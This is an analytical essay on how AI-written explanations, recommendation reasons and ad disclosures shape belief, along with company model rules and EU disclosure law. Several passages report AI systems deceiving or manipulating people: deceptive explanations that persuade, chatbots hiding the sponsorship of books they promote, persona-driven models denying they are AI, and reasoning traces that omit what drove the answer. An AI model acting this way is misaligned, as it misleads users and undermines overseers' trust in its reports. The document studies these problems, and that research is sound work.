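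The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones. People did change their ratings more after deceptive explanations, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. But this doesn't show that lies are better arguments. If people start out leaning toward the truth, deceptive explanations have more room to change their ratings. For example, someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

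For false headlines, people believed deceptive explanations less when the stated reason did not support the verdict. The drop was 0.35 points, about as much as the explanations had added. For true headlines, bad logic made no significant difference. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly harder to mislead. People who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation.

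Even researchers looking for false explanations can miss a plausible one. The 2024 preprint of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, also covered trivia, and one of its printed examples classifies the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. The "honest" explanation is that the box has a matte black coating, and the "deceptive" one is that it is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. Flight recorders are in fact orange. This mistake doesn't affect the published paper's results, which cover only headlines.

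A fluent reason can therefore persuade people whether or not it is true, so an assistant doesn't protect its users just by explaining itself. Users also need some way to discover that the reason is wrong, such as a link, a visible contradiction or an argument they can follow, and enough at stake to check. Otherwise, requiring an AI to give reasons would also make a dishonest AI more convincing.

An AI that deceives people can lose influence over them later if they notice. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people who had resisted a language model's deceptive arguments were much less likely to go along with it afterward. This did not happen with human persuaders. But someone who accepts a false explanation has no reason to become more careful.

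## Reasons given for recommended films and adverts

Someone who watches a recommended film soon knows whether they like it, whereas someone who believes a false headline may never find out that it was false. Researchers can therefore test whether the reasons given for a recommendation help people choose well or only get them to press play. A very large test at Netflix mainly measured whether the reasons got people to press play.

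Kong, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations*, compared recommendations with and without explanations on Netflix's mobile app. The five-week test covered tens of millions of members. With explanations, viewing shifted by 0.2% toward titles members had not watched before, and sessions in which they found something to play rose by 0.3%. Both changes were statistically significant.

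These changes are relative, and the absolute differences are very small. If half of sessions without explanations ended in a play, 50.15% of sessions with them would, or 15 more plays in every 10,000 sessions. Kong and colleagues say that gains of this size are meaningful for a single feature on a service as large as Netflix.

### How Netflix wrote and checked its reasons

Each explanation linked the recommended title to something the member had already watched. One example describes a "funny, heartfelt holiday romance" and compares it to *My Secret Santa*. A language model wrote the explanations. There were hundreds of thousands of different ones each week, far too many for people to check, so Netflix had another language model judge them.

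The judge applied three pass-or-fail requirements. Netflix keeps the exact wording confidential, but Kong and colleagues write that explanations have to be accurate, specific to the title, and free of sensitive or offensive content. When an explanation failed, the first model received the reason for the failure and tried again, up to three times. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed. Netflix dropped the rest because it considered a bad reason more harmful than none.

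People also reviewed about 300 explanations a week and found problems that the judge's scores did not reveal. For example, some explanations compared two stand-up specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

The judge saw the explanation and information about the titles it mentioned, which was enough to check whether the titles were similar, but not whether the ranking system had recommended one of them because of that similarity. Netflix also wrote its explanations for titles rather than for individual members, and a separate model then picked the best-fitting explanation for each member. A member could therefore see an explanation that was true and relevant but unrelated to why the title had been recommended to them.

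Kong and colleagues report only the results they considered most relevant to discovering new titles. They don't say whether members finished what they started, enjoyed it, trusted Netflix more or kept their subscriptions. Nobody complained to Netflix about the quality of the explanations, but few people would complain about one sentence under a film.

Also, no group saw a short description without the comparison. Some members may have pressed play because they learned that the film was a holiday romance, not because it resembled something they had watched.

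### Tests that changed the recommendations too

Other companies have reported much larger effects, but they changed what they recommended at the same time. In *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (2026), recommendations with rationales got 1.48 times as many clicks as human-curated ones and 1.61 times as many as those from an older machine-learning system. But a new model had also chosen the items, and in separate tests it chose better when it wrote a rationale first. YouTube Music's two-week test, described in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026), added both AI-written rationales and additional artists.

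Better recommendations can produce large gains without any explanation. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (Holzleitner, Leitner and colleagues, 2026) describes several tests on news sites in which a new algorithm raised click rates by 30% to 38%. Netflix's gains were about a hundredth of that, although plays and clicks aren't directly comparable. A 48% rise from a new system that also gives reasons is therefore very weak evidence that the reasons helped.

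### Reasons people want but don't read

An earlier test at Blendle, a Dutch news service, found no detectable effect. In *Do News Consumers Want Explanations for Personalized News Rankings?*, ter Hoeve, Heruer and colleagues (2017) first surveyed Blendle's users. They emailed 541 people, and 120 replied. Of those, 65 said they would find it useful to know why they were seeing an article, and another 24 said "somewhat." People who cared about the subject may have been more likely to reply.

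For the next 24 days, some users could see reasons such as "Because you often read about" a topic. They opened 0.33% more articles than users who could not, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .77). Netflix's gain in plays was about the same size, but it was statistically significant because Netflix's test was much larger. Blendle's result is therefore no evidence that explanations work less well for news than for films.

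The reasons were also easy to miss because they appeared only when someone moved the cursor over a small "i" icon. Only 9.8% of users with access to reasons ever saw one. If seeing a reason made people open 3% more articles, the average for the whole group would rise by about 0.3%. Ter Hoeve and colleagues suggest that a more prominent design might produce a different result.

The survey and the test are consistent, because people can value being able to find out why they are seeing something without wanting to look it up for every article. The right to an explanation may reassure them or be useful only when a recommendation seems strange. A count of opened articles can't measure either benefit.

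### Generic and personal reasons

What a reason says may matter, as well as whether people see it. Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2026), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, asked 759 Americans about films they had not seen. One group saw recommendations without explanations. The other two groups saw explanations of up to 100 words per film, written by GPT-4 Turbo. The generic version discussed only the film, while the personal version linked it to films the participant had watched.

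| Average rating (1–7) | No explanation | Generic | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |
| Understanding of and trust in the recommendation | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |

The drop in willingness to watch that Feng and colleagues report for generic explanations could be due to chance. They call it significant, but it was 0.23 points with a standard error of 0.13 in the statistical model that allows for several ratings from the same person. In the same model, personal explanations raised willingness by 0.28 points, which was still significant, though only narrowly. The evidence that personal explanations improved people's understanding and trust is stronger.

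A smaller experiment with 140 people and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave similar results. Both experiments measured only what people said they would do, and nobody watched a film. The researchers also excluded almost half of the 1,401 people who completed the main survey, mostly for failing attention checks or answering too fast. The remaining participants may therefore have read the explanations more carefully than a typical viewer would.

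Personal explanations can also misjudge people's tastes. The system had data on which films participants had watched, but not on whether they had liked them. Someone who watched a war film only to keep a relative company could receive an enthusiastic case for another one. Feng and colleagues warn that people may lose trust in a system that gets their tastes wrong.

In a follow-up interview, one man said the recommended films didn't interest him, but added, "Felt like I understood the movies weren't for me." A company that measures success by plays would record this as a failure, although the explanation may have saved him from watching a two-hour film he wouldn't have enjoyed.

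### Selling a film or helping someone judge it

In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney distinguished explanations that get people to try an item, which they called "promotion," from explanations that help people judge accurately whether they will like it, which they called "satisfaction." Researchers now usually call the first quality persuasiveness and the second effectiveness.

Both can be measured with three ratings from the same person. Before seeing the explanation, the person predicts the rating they will give a film (*r*₀). They predict it again after seeing the explanation (*r*₁), then rate the film after watching it (*r*₂).

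- Persuasiveness is *r*₁ − *r*₀, the change in expectation.
- Effectiveness is how close *r*₁ − *r*₂ is to zero. A positive difference means the person expected too much.

Suppose someone looks at a recommended film's title and poster and expects to rate it 5 out of 10. The recommendation could come with the explanation that people with similar tastes gave the film a 9, or that it is slow, has little dialogue and never solves its mystery. Both explanations are true, and the person would rate the film 4 after watching it.

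| Explanation | Before (*r*₀) | After explanation (*r*₁) | After watching (*r*₂) | Persuasiveness | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar people's ratings | 5 | 8 | 4 | +3 | +4 |
| Description of the film | 5 | 4 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The description is effective, but it puts the person off watching the film. The ratings from similar people are persuasive but ineffective, so a service that judged explanations by how often they led people to play a film would choose the ratings.

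That doesn't mean that an honest explanation has to be unpersuasive. The change in expectation can be split into two parts:

*r*₁ − *r*₀ = (*r*₂ − *r*₀) + (*r*₁ − *r*₂)

The first part is the change the person's experience would justify, and the second is overselling. If the person loved the film and rated it 8, the same three-point rise would be entirely justified. An effective explanation raises people's expectations when they underestimate a film and lowers them when they overestimate it.

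Average error can make an explanation look more effective than it is. If half the viewers overestimate how much they will like a film by three points and the other half underestimate it by three, the average error is zero even though the explanation has helped nobody. Researchers therefore also need to check whether the people who expect to like a film most are the ones who do.

#### Which explanations oversell

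Ratings from similar users seem to be better at persuading people to try an item than at helping them judge it accurately. According to Sharma and Cosley, an early study by Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues compared 21 ways of explaining film recommendations and found that a chart of similar users' ratings made people most likely to want to see the film. Bilgic and Mooney found that people judged an item less accurately from such ratings than from keywords it shared with things they already knew.

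*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems* (2024), a later comparison, points in the same direction but is inconclusive. Two styles of explanation that used ratings from similar people were marginally more persuasive than the others. Explanations based on the item's content led to slightly more accurate expectations, but the difference wasn't significant.

Watching a film takes two hours, so some researchers have people rate a full description instead. *Concentrating on the Impact* (2023) compared people's ratings of an item after an explanation with their ratings after a full description. This can reveal an explanation that oversells the item compared with the description, but if the description is also too flattering, the explanation will look accurate.

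Overselling could affect what people watch. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) used a field experiment on a film recommendation site to separate two ways a recommendation might work. It can bring a film to someone's attention, or it can change how much they expect to like it. Changing expectations had the stronger influence, particularly for less experienced viewers. If people already treat the recommendation as evidence of quality, a flattering reason could raise their expectations further.

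### Friends' names and unfamiliar musicians

In *Do Social Explanations Work?*, Sharma and Cosley (2013) tested both aims with music, because people can sample a musician in a few minutes. They showed 237 participants, recruited at a university, the names and photos of artists the participants did not know, each with one of five kinds of true statement about who had liked the artist on Facebook. Participants rated how likely they were to check out each artist on a scale from 0 to 10.

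At least three days later, 175 of them listened to popular songs by artists chosen at random from those each person had rated. This time they saw no explanations, and they rated how much they liked each artist. A streaming service usually gets ratings only from people who decided to watch, so it learns little about good films that people skipped because of its explanations.

| Explanation | Likelihood of checking out the artist | Liking after listening |
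|---|---|---|
| Name of a random friend who liked the artist | 2.08 | 4.57 |
| Number of friends who did | 2.12 | 4.14 |
| Number of Facebook users who did | 2.36 | 4.86 |
| Name of a close friend who did | 2.52 | 4.57 |
| Name of a close friend and number of friends | 2.71 | 4.63 |

People rated themselves 0.63 points more likely to check out an artist when the explanation named a close friend and gave the number of friends than when it named a random friend. After listening, they liked the artists only 0.06 points more, and none of the differences in liking were significant. The correlation between people's interest in an artist and their later liking was 0.17, so interest accounted for only about 3% of the variation in liking.

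Every statement was true, unlike the deceptive explanations in Danry's experiment, but a friend's approval can still be a poor guide to one's own taste. Some participants knew this and used the friends' names to reject artists. One ruled out artists solely because of which friend had liked them, and admitted that this "may be an incorrect judgment."

Sharma and Cosley conclude that explanations are persuasive but "may lead people astray." However, nobody rated the artists without first seeing an explanation, so the experiment shows that some explanations persuaded people more than others, but not how persuasive any of them was. That comparison is also imperfect, because the researchers had to skip artists that no close friend had liked, so the close-friend explanations covered a different set of artists.

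The evidence for the second claim is weaker. It is hard to guess how a band sounds from its name and photo, so the correlation might have been just as low with no explanation. To show that explanations mislead people, researchers would have to find that expectations were less accurate with explanations than without.

### Ads that reveal how they found their audience

Explaining why an ad was shown can reveal something people dislike. The explanations in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) revealed how a company had used people's personal data, which a "Sponsored" label does not.

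Kim, Barasz and John first asked 149 people which of 30 targeting practices Facebook should use. People were more willing to accept ads based on their activity on the same website (4.58 out of 7) than on other websites (3.05). They also preferred ads based on what they had said about themselves (4.08) to ads based on what the company had inferred (3.11). The researchers compare these preferences to ordinary manners. Someone may happily tell two friends about a diet but object if one friend tells the other, or if a friend guesses.

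Two experiments tested whether revealing how an ad used people's data changed their interest in it. In one, 449 people browsed films and then saw an ad for an invented online bookstore. In the other, 348 people answered questions about themselves and then saw an ad for an online art gallery. Some saw no explanation, while others saw that the ad used data in a way people generally accept or one they generally don't.

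| Ad | No explanation | Accepted practice | Disliked practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookstore | 3.87 | 3.56 (clicks on this site) | 2.83 (clicks on another site) |
| Art gallery | 2.96 | 3.10 (stated information) | 2.52 (inferred information) |

The numbers are people's average interest in visiting the store and buying from it, on a scale from 1 to 7. Revealing a disliked practice lowered interest by about 0.6 standard deviations for the bookstore and 0.3 for the gallery. The share of the ad's effect that remained can't be calculated, because every group saw an ad.

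Revealing an accepted practice made no significant difference, but this doesn't show that it was harmless. The bookstore data are compatible with a loss of about 0.7 points, which is two-thirds of the loss from revealing a disliked practice.

Kim, Barasz and John attribute the losses to people coming to care more about privacy than about relevant ads. In both experiments, people who saw a disliked practice put more weight on privacy. But the researchers measured this after asking about interest in the store, so people who disliked the ad may have given privacy as their reason. The paper also reports the same estimate and standard error for this explanation in three separate studies, which is probably a copying mistake in at least one of them.

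In a third study, researchers asked 462 Facebook users to find the first ad in their feed and open Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing it. People were more interested in the ad when the explanation described more accepted practices and fewer disliked ones, particularly if they trusted Facebook. However, the researchers did not control who saw which ad, and ads based on what someone does on Facebook may simply match their interests better.

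#### Two loyalty programs

The researchers then ran two field experiments in 2017 on websites where members of loyalty programs spend their points. Each site had a sidebar of suggested products, which some members saw under the title "Recommended." On the first site, which 9,079 people used during the two-week test, other members saw the title "Recommended based on your clicks on our site." On the second, which had 1,862 users, they saw "Recommended based on what you've shared with us."

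| Outcome | First site, no reason | First site, reason | Second site, no reason | Second site, reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of clicks on recommended products | 9% | 10% | 8% | 12% |
| Seconds on those products' pages | 6.35 | 8.52 | 5.98 | 8.31 |
| Average revenue from them | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Adding a few words to give a reason raised clicks on both sites. The title containing the reason was in plain view, whereas Blendle had put its reasons behind an icon, which may be why these results are so different from Blendle's. More clicks didn't reliably lead to more sales. Revenue rose on the first site (p = .04), but on the second it was lower with the reason, a difference that could be due to chance.

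These results are less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis of the first site used about 279,000 observations from 9,079 people, or roughly 31 per person. The reported margins of error for clicks are about as small as they would be if every observation came from a different person. But someone who clicks once is probably more likely to click again, so the margins should probably be wider. The increases in clicks are probably large enough to remain significant with wider margins, but the increase in revenue might not be.

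The field experiments also do not show why the titles worked. Kim, Barasz and John chose loyalty programs because members tend to trust the company, but they did not compare trusted sites with distrusted ones. Members may have clicked more because the company was open about the data it used. Or "based on your clicks" may have suggested that the products would suit them, in which case the same words could have raised clicks even if they were false. Showing another group the title above randomly chosen products would help separate these explanations.

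The field data aren't public, so other researchers can't reanalyze them. The field experiments tested only practices that people accept, so the evidence that disclosure can reduce interest comes from surveys in which people couldn't click or buy. A replication should include a title that reveals a disliked practice, such as tracking people on other websites.

Companies usually choose which practices to reveal, and these results give them a reason to be selective. Suppose a store picks products using both a customer's clicks on its own site and data bought from another company. The title "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" would be true and might raise sales, but it would leave out the purchased data, which the customer is more likely to object to.

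## Rules for assistants meant to be honest and helpful

A rule against lying would not stop a store from mentioning only the data practices its customers accept. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules go further and forbid their models to manipulate people. EU law also requires some disclosures from chatbot providers and political advertisers.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want from their models

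Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave. Claude may change someone's mind with evidence, sound arguments, or appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or pursue a hidden agenda. Anthropic adds that if Claude would be reluctant to disclose how it is influencing someone, the influence is probably bad. Businesses that build products on Claude can give it another name and keep their instructions confidential, but they can't instruct it to deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

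Anthropic also wants the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer to reflect what actually produced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have fallen well short of that, because when a hint influenced its answer, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Anthropic mostly relies on principles and judgment. *Claude's new constitution* explains that fixed rules make a model's behavior more predictable and easier to test, but can work badly in situations nobody foresaw. The rule of thumb is hard to test because an outsider can check whether a chatbot denied being an AI, but not whether it would have been reluctant to disclose something.

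The October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, the Model Spec, lists "red-line" principles for every use of its models, including a commitment not to allow their use for targeted or large-scale manipulation (OpenAI, 2025). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the company rewrote the document on October 29, 2026, but left the red lines unchanged.

Two of the five core values in the new version concern influence. Under honesty and transparency, the model should tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Under human agency, it should help people understand their situation and decide and act on their own. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when someone asks it to, but should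 otherwise approach questions objectively. It may also point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells the model not to treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

These rules are clearer about a model's own agenda than about a customer's. An earlier version, quoted in Kowatek's *OpenAI pledges that its models won’t censor viewpoints*, barred models from steering users in pursuit of an agenda "of [their] own," but the political chatbot and the eBook assistants were pursuing someone else's. In the 2025 version, OpenAI promised ChatGPT users transparency about the important rules behind the model's behavior, but only encouraged outside developers to offer the same. OpenAI also kept the full reasoning trace hidden, partly because it may contain content that breaks the rules and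 partly for competitive reasons.

Models don't always follow these documents. In the eBook experiment, both companies' models promoted sponsored books under instructions to hide the sponsorship. In *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79% for adherence but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's own rules. Those models are old now, but Constantin reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current ones "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

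### What EU law requires

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The rule doesn't apply where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This exception could cover many chatbots, since 98% of the people who saw the UK political chatbot without a label knew it was an AI.

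The Act does not require chatbots to reveal their aims. Article 5 has banned some manipulative and deceptive AI techniques since February 2025, but only where they seriously impair people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban probably would not cover the bank's chatbot, because its bad advice never cost an investor more than about 13 pence.

Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which took effect on October 10, 2025, requires more of political adverts. Each one needs a label that identifies it as political advertising, names the sponsor, and states whether the advertiser used targeting and which election, referendum or legislative process the advert concerns, if any. A fuller notice gives details such as the amount spent and the source of the money. The definition of political advertising covers messages in any medium, so it would probably include a campaign's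 chatbot, but probably not an ordinary assistant that answers a voter's question with no campaign or payment behind it.

Naming an advert's sponsor tells people whose interest it serves, but may not make them much more resistant to it. Everyone in the UK experiment read that the chat was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot still moved opinions by about 13 points when people didn't see the card describing its instructions. Neither EU law would have required the campaign to show those instructions.

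### Asking a chatbot whether it is human

A provider can comply with Article 50(1) by putting a badge on its website, but someone who answers a phone call won't see it, and a business that builds on the model may leave it out. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that, at minimum, the model itself should always admit to being an AI when someone asks directly. This would spare people who enjoy role-play from constant reminders. A chatbot playing a romantic partner could answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" but not to "Are you a human?"

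They tested six models in text, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and EVI, from the voice-AI company Hume. Each model answered 20 versions of the question under 35 sets of instructions, with ten repeats, giving 7,000 answers per model.

When instructed to be a helpful assistant, every model except EVI almost always said it was an AI. Giving the models a simple persona, such as a 20-year-old named Jane, lowered the rate to under 50% for most of them. Telling them to stay in character lowered it further. When told never to admit being an AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time.

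Evasive replies counted as failures, so these figures don't show how often the models claimed to be human. But the persona result is worrying because a company could accidentally suppress honest answers by giving its customer-service bot a name and a friendly personality.

Gausen and colleagues also added the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions. When the instructions also told the model not to admit this, the disclosure rate stayed below 25%. This was a hard test because the model had to disobey one of two orders in the same prompt. The model might follow the rule more reliably if developers trained it to put that rule above any customer's instructions. Gausen and colleagues recommend such training, along with filters that detect questions about whether the model is an AI and correct its replies.

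The experiment used single-question conversations in English and included no models from Anthropic or Google, so it can't show whether Claude follows Anthropic's rule or how the newest models behave. A truthful answer also doesn't help people who never think to ask, such as a parent who hears a cloned voice begging for ransom money.

### The disclosure test

Anthropic's rule of thumb is close to what one could call the disclosure test, which treats an influence as suspect if it would stop working once people knew its method. The idea has a long history in political philosophy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society. His "publicity condition" required them to assume that everyone would know the principles they chose, which rules out principles that would work only if citizens didn't know about them.

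In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein borrowed the condition, arguing that a government should not use a nudge it would be unable or unwilling to defend in public. A nudge steers people by changing how options are presented, without removing any or making them much more expensive. Their rule depends on the official's willingness to defend the nudge, while the disclosure test depends on how disclosure affects the person. A campaign might be happy to defend its chatbot in public even if voters would trust the chatbot less after reading its prompt.

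Luc Bovens argued in *The Ethics of Nudge* (2009) that nudges typically work better when people are unaware of them. He also distinguished between a government announcing that it uses nudges and disclosing each particular one. Orchinik and Rand's warning that people can prompt AI models to manipulate was a general announcement, while the UK card disclosed one particular attempt.

Defaults, the options people get if they do nothing, look like good candidates to fail the test because they seem to rely on inertia. In most experiments, however, they have passed:

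- In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues had people complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records what medical care someone would want if they became too ill to say. The default still influenced people's choices after the researchers told them about it.
- In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Hendrik Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise contributions toward cutting carbon emissions. Telling people about its likely influence, its purpose or both made no significant difference.
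- In *Transparency Effects on Policy Compliance* (2019), Yavor Paunov and colleagues found that explaining how a default works can make it more effective.

People might keep following a default after it is disclosed because they approve of it, or because they don't know how to correct for its influence. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016), by Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar, gives some support to the second explanation. In their experiments, disclosure did little to weaken the effect of defaults, but asking people to spell out their own preferences did weaken it.

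### Putting a number on the test

The surviving share turns the test into a number. The experiments on politics, shopping and investment give:

| Experiment | Effect with disclosure ÷ effect without | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|
| Political chatbot | 6.3 / 12.6 | 50% |
| Shopping chatbot | (55.5 − 26.8) / (61.2 − 26.8) | 83% |
| Investment chatbot | (90.0 − 35.2) / (87.2 − 34.4) | 104% |

For shopping, 26.8% of people chose a sponsored book after a neutral chat. For investment, each figure in brackets is the difference between how often people chose the better fund when the chatbot promoted it and when the chatbot promoted the worse one.

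The experiments differ too much to show that voters resist a disclosed interest and investors don't. The political experiment measured a shift along a scale, while the others counted choices, which change only when someone's preference crosses a threshold. The disclosures also varied in detail. The political one revealed part of the prompt, while the investment one mentioned an unspecified bonus. Only the political experiment randomly assigned people to the two versions being compared.

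These estimates are also imprecise. If opinions in the political experiment would have drifted 2 points toward the policy anyway, the surviving share would be 4.3/10.6, or 41%. Even with no drift, the share could be anywhere from about 27% to 65%, given the uncertainty in the measured loss. For shopping, the range is about 56% to 111%. The choice of baseline matters less there. Using the search engine's 22.4% as the baseline instead of the neutral chat gives a share of 85%.

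#### A high share can hide bad advice

The investment chatbot has the highest share of the three, yet even after the bank's interest was disclosed, its bad advice cut the proportion of investors who chose the better fund from 63.7% to 35.2%. Influence can persist after disclosure because it is honest or because people can't use what they have learned.

Calculating the share separately for good and bad advice makes this easier to see. Measured against the 63.7% who chose well alone, the share for good advice is

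(90.0 − 63.7) / (87.2 − 63.7) = 112%

and the share for bad advice is

(63.7 − 35.2) / (63.7 − 34.4) = 97%

An ideal disclosure would keep the share near 100% for good advice and lower it toward zero for bad advice. This disclosure barely changed either share.

A low share doesn't prove that an adviser was dishonest, either. DiGiuseppe and Robison's truthful chatbot lost about a quarter of its influence when people read that it might be biased against their party. People can overreact to a disclosure as well as ignore it. The test is therefore more useful as a warning than as proof, and someone still has to check whether the advice was good.

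### What this means for design

An assistant with a commercial or political interest should disclose whose interest it is and which direction it favors, as in "The bank earns a bonus if you choose Fund A." DiGiuseppe and Robison's results support naming the direction, since a notice that AI may be biased, without saying how, made almost no difference. But Orchinik and Rand found no detectable benefit from adding the chatbot's actual aim to a general warning about manipulation. The eBook labels identified the promoted books, yet most of the chatbot's influence remained, which suggests that naming the direction isn't enough. Designers could also try describing the method, for example by warning that the assistant will describe the other books less favorably.

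The evidence for providing sources is better. In Kim and Vaughan's experiment, links reduced over-reliance even though most participants never opened one. Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort suggests quoting the relevant sentence from the source next to the claim, so that readers can check the claim without searching for the passage. The quotation has to be accurate, because a misleading one would reassure people who don't open the source.

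Letting users form a view before they see the advice is easy, but the evidence for it is weaker. In the skin study, it made no clear difference to people's final accuracy. Giving a first answer doesn't protect people much by itself. The medical students in Khanna's study all gave one, and those who were right still moved most of their points to other drugs after wrong advice.

The assistant can see from the user's first answer where they disagree, which is where its advice can do the most good or harm. A short confirmation is enough when they agree, but when they disagree, the assistant could give the best case for the user's answer along with the case for its own. In a small experiment by Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanations were the most promising format for catching mistakes.

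Companies should also test explanations on wrong answers, because an overall average can hide the kind of harm found in the skin study if the AI is usually right. Ordinary use produces few errors to study. Suppose people accept about half of an assistant's wrong answers, and a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in that rate. Assuming independent judgments, it needs about 1,570 wrong answers with the explanation and as many without. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, the company has to collect roughly 31,000 answers for each version and find the wrong ones. Planting known errors in an experiment, and correcting them for participants afterward, takes much less work.

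*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's suite of tests for measuring how well models follow its Model Spec. Testing whether an explanation misleads people is a separate task that requires human participants, because an explanation can comply with every rule on honesty and still persuade someone that a harmless mole is a melanoma.

### The cost in time and use

Companies can object that these steps make an assistant slower and less pleasant. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and NASA researchers found PaperTrail harder to use than ordinary citations. An assistant that people abandon doesn't help them, and they may switch to a less careful one.

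The best reply is that most of the burden is avoidable, because users need to check only when enough is at stake. Suppose checking takes 30 seconds of a user's time, worth 10 cents, and the assistant is right 95% of the time. By the earlier formula, checking is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth more than $2. An assistant can therefore slow users down when they ask about a pension without doing so when they ask about a film's running time.

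An assistant can disclose an interest in a sentence or two. The eBook labels did not clearly lower people's ratings of the chatbot, and the political card did not shorten conversations. Some drops in use are also harmless. People may stop asking questions because they are satisfied, and a customer who leaves after learning about a commission may be making a good decision.

This reply is weaker for a company whose competitors disclose nothing. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it gives developers broad latitude because it trusts that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market." But a company can lose users only over problems they notice, and few of the eBook shoppers noticed any bias when the chatbot hid its sales pitch.

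A law that binds every company removes the advantage of staying silent, but some companies may withdraw the service rather than comply. Google and Meta both stopped carrying political ads in the EU instead of operating under the 2024 regulation, complaining that its requirements were unclear or unworkable.
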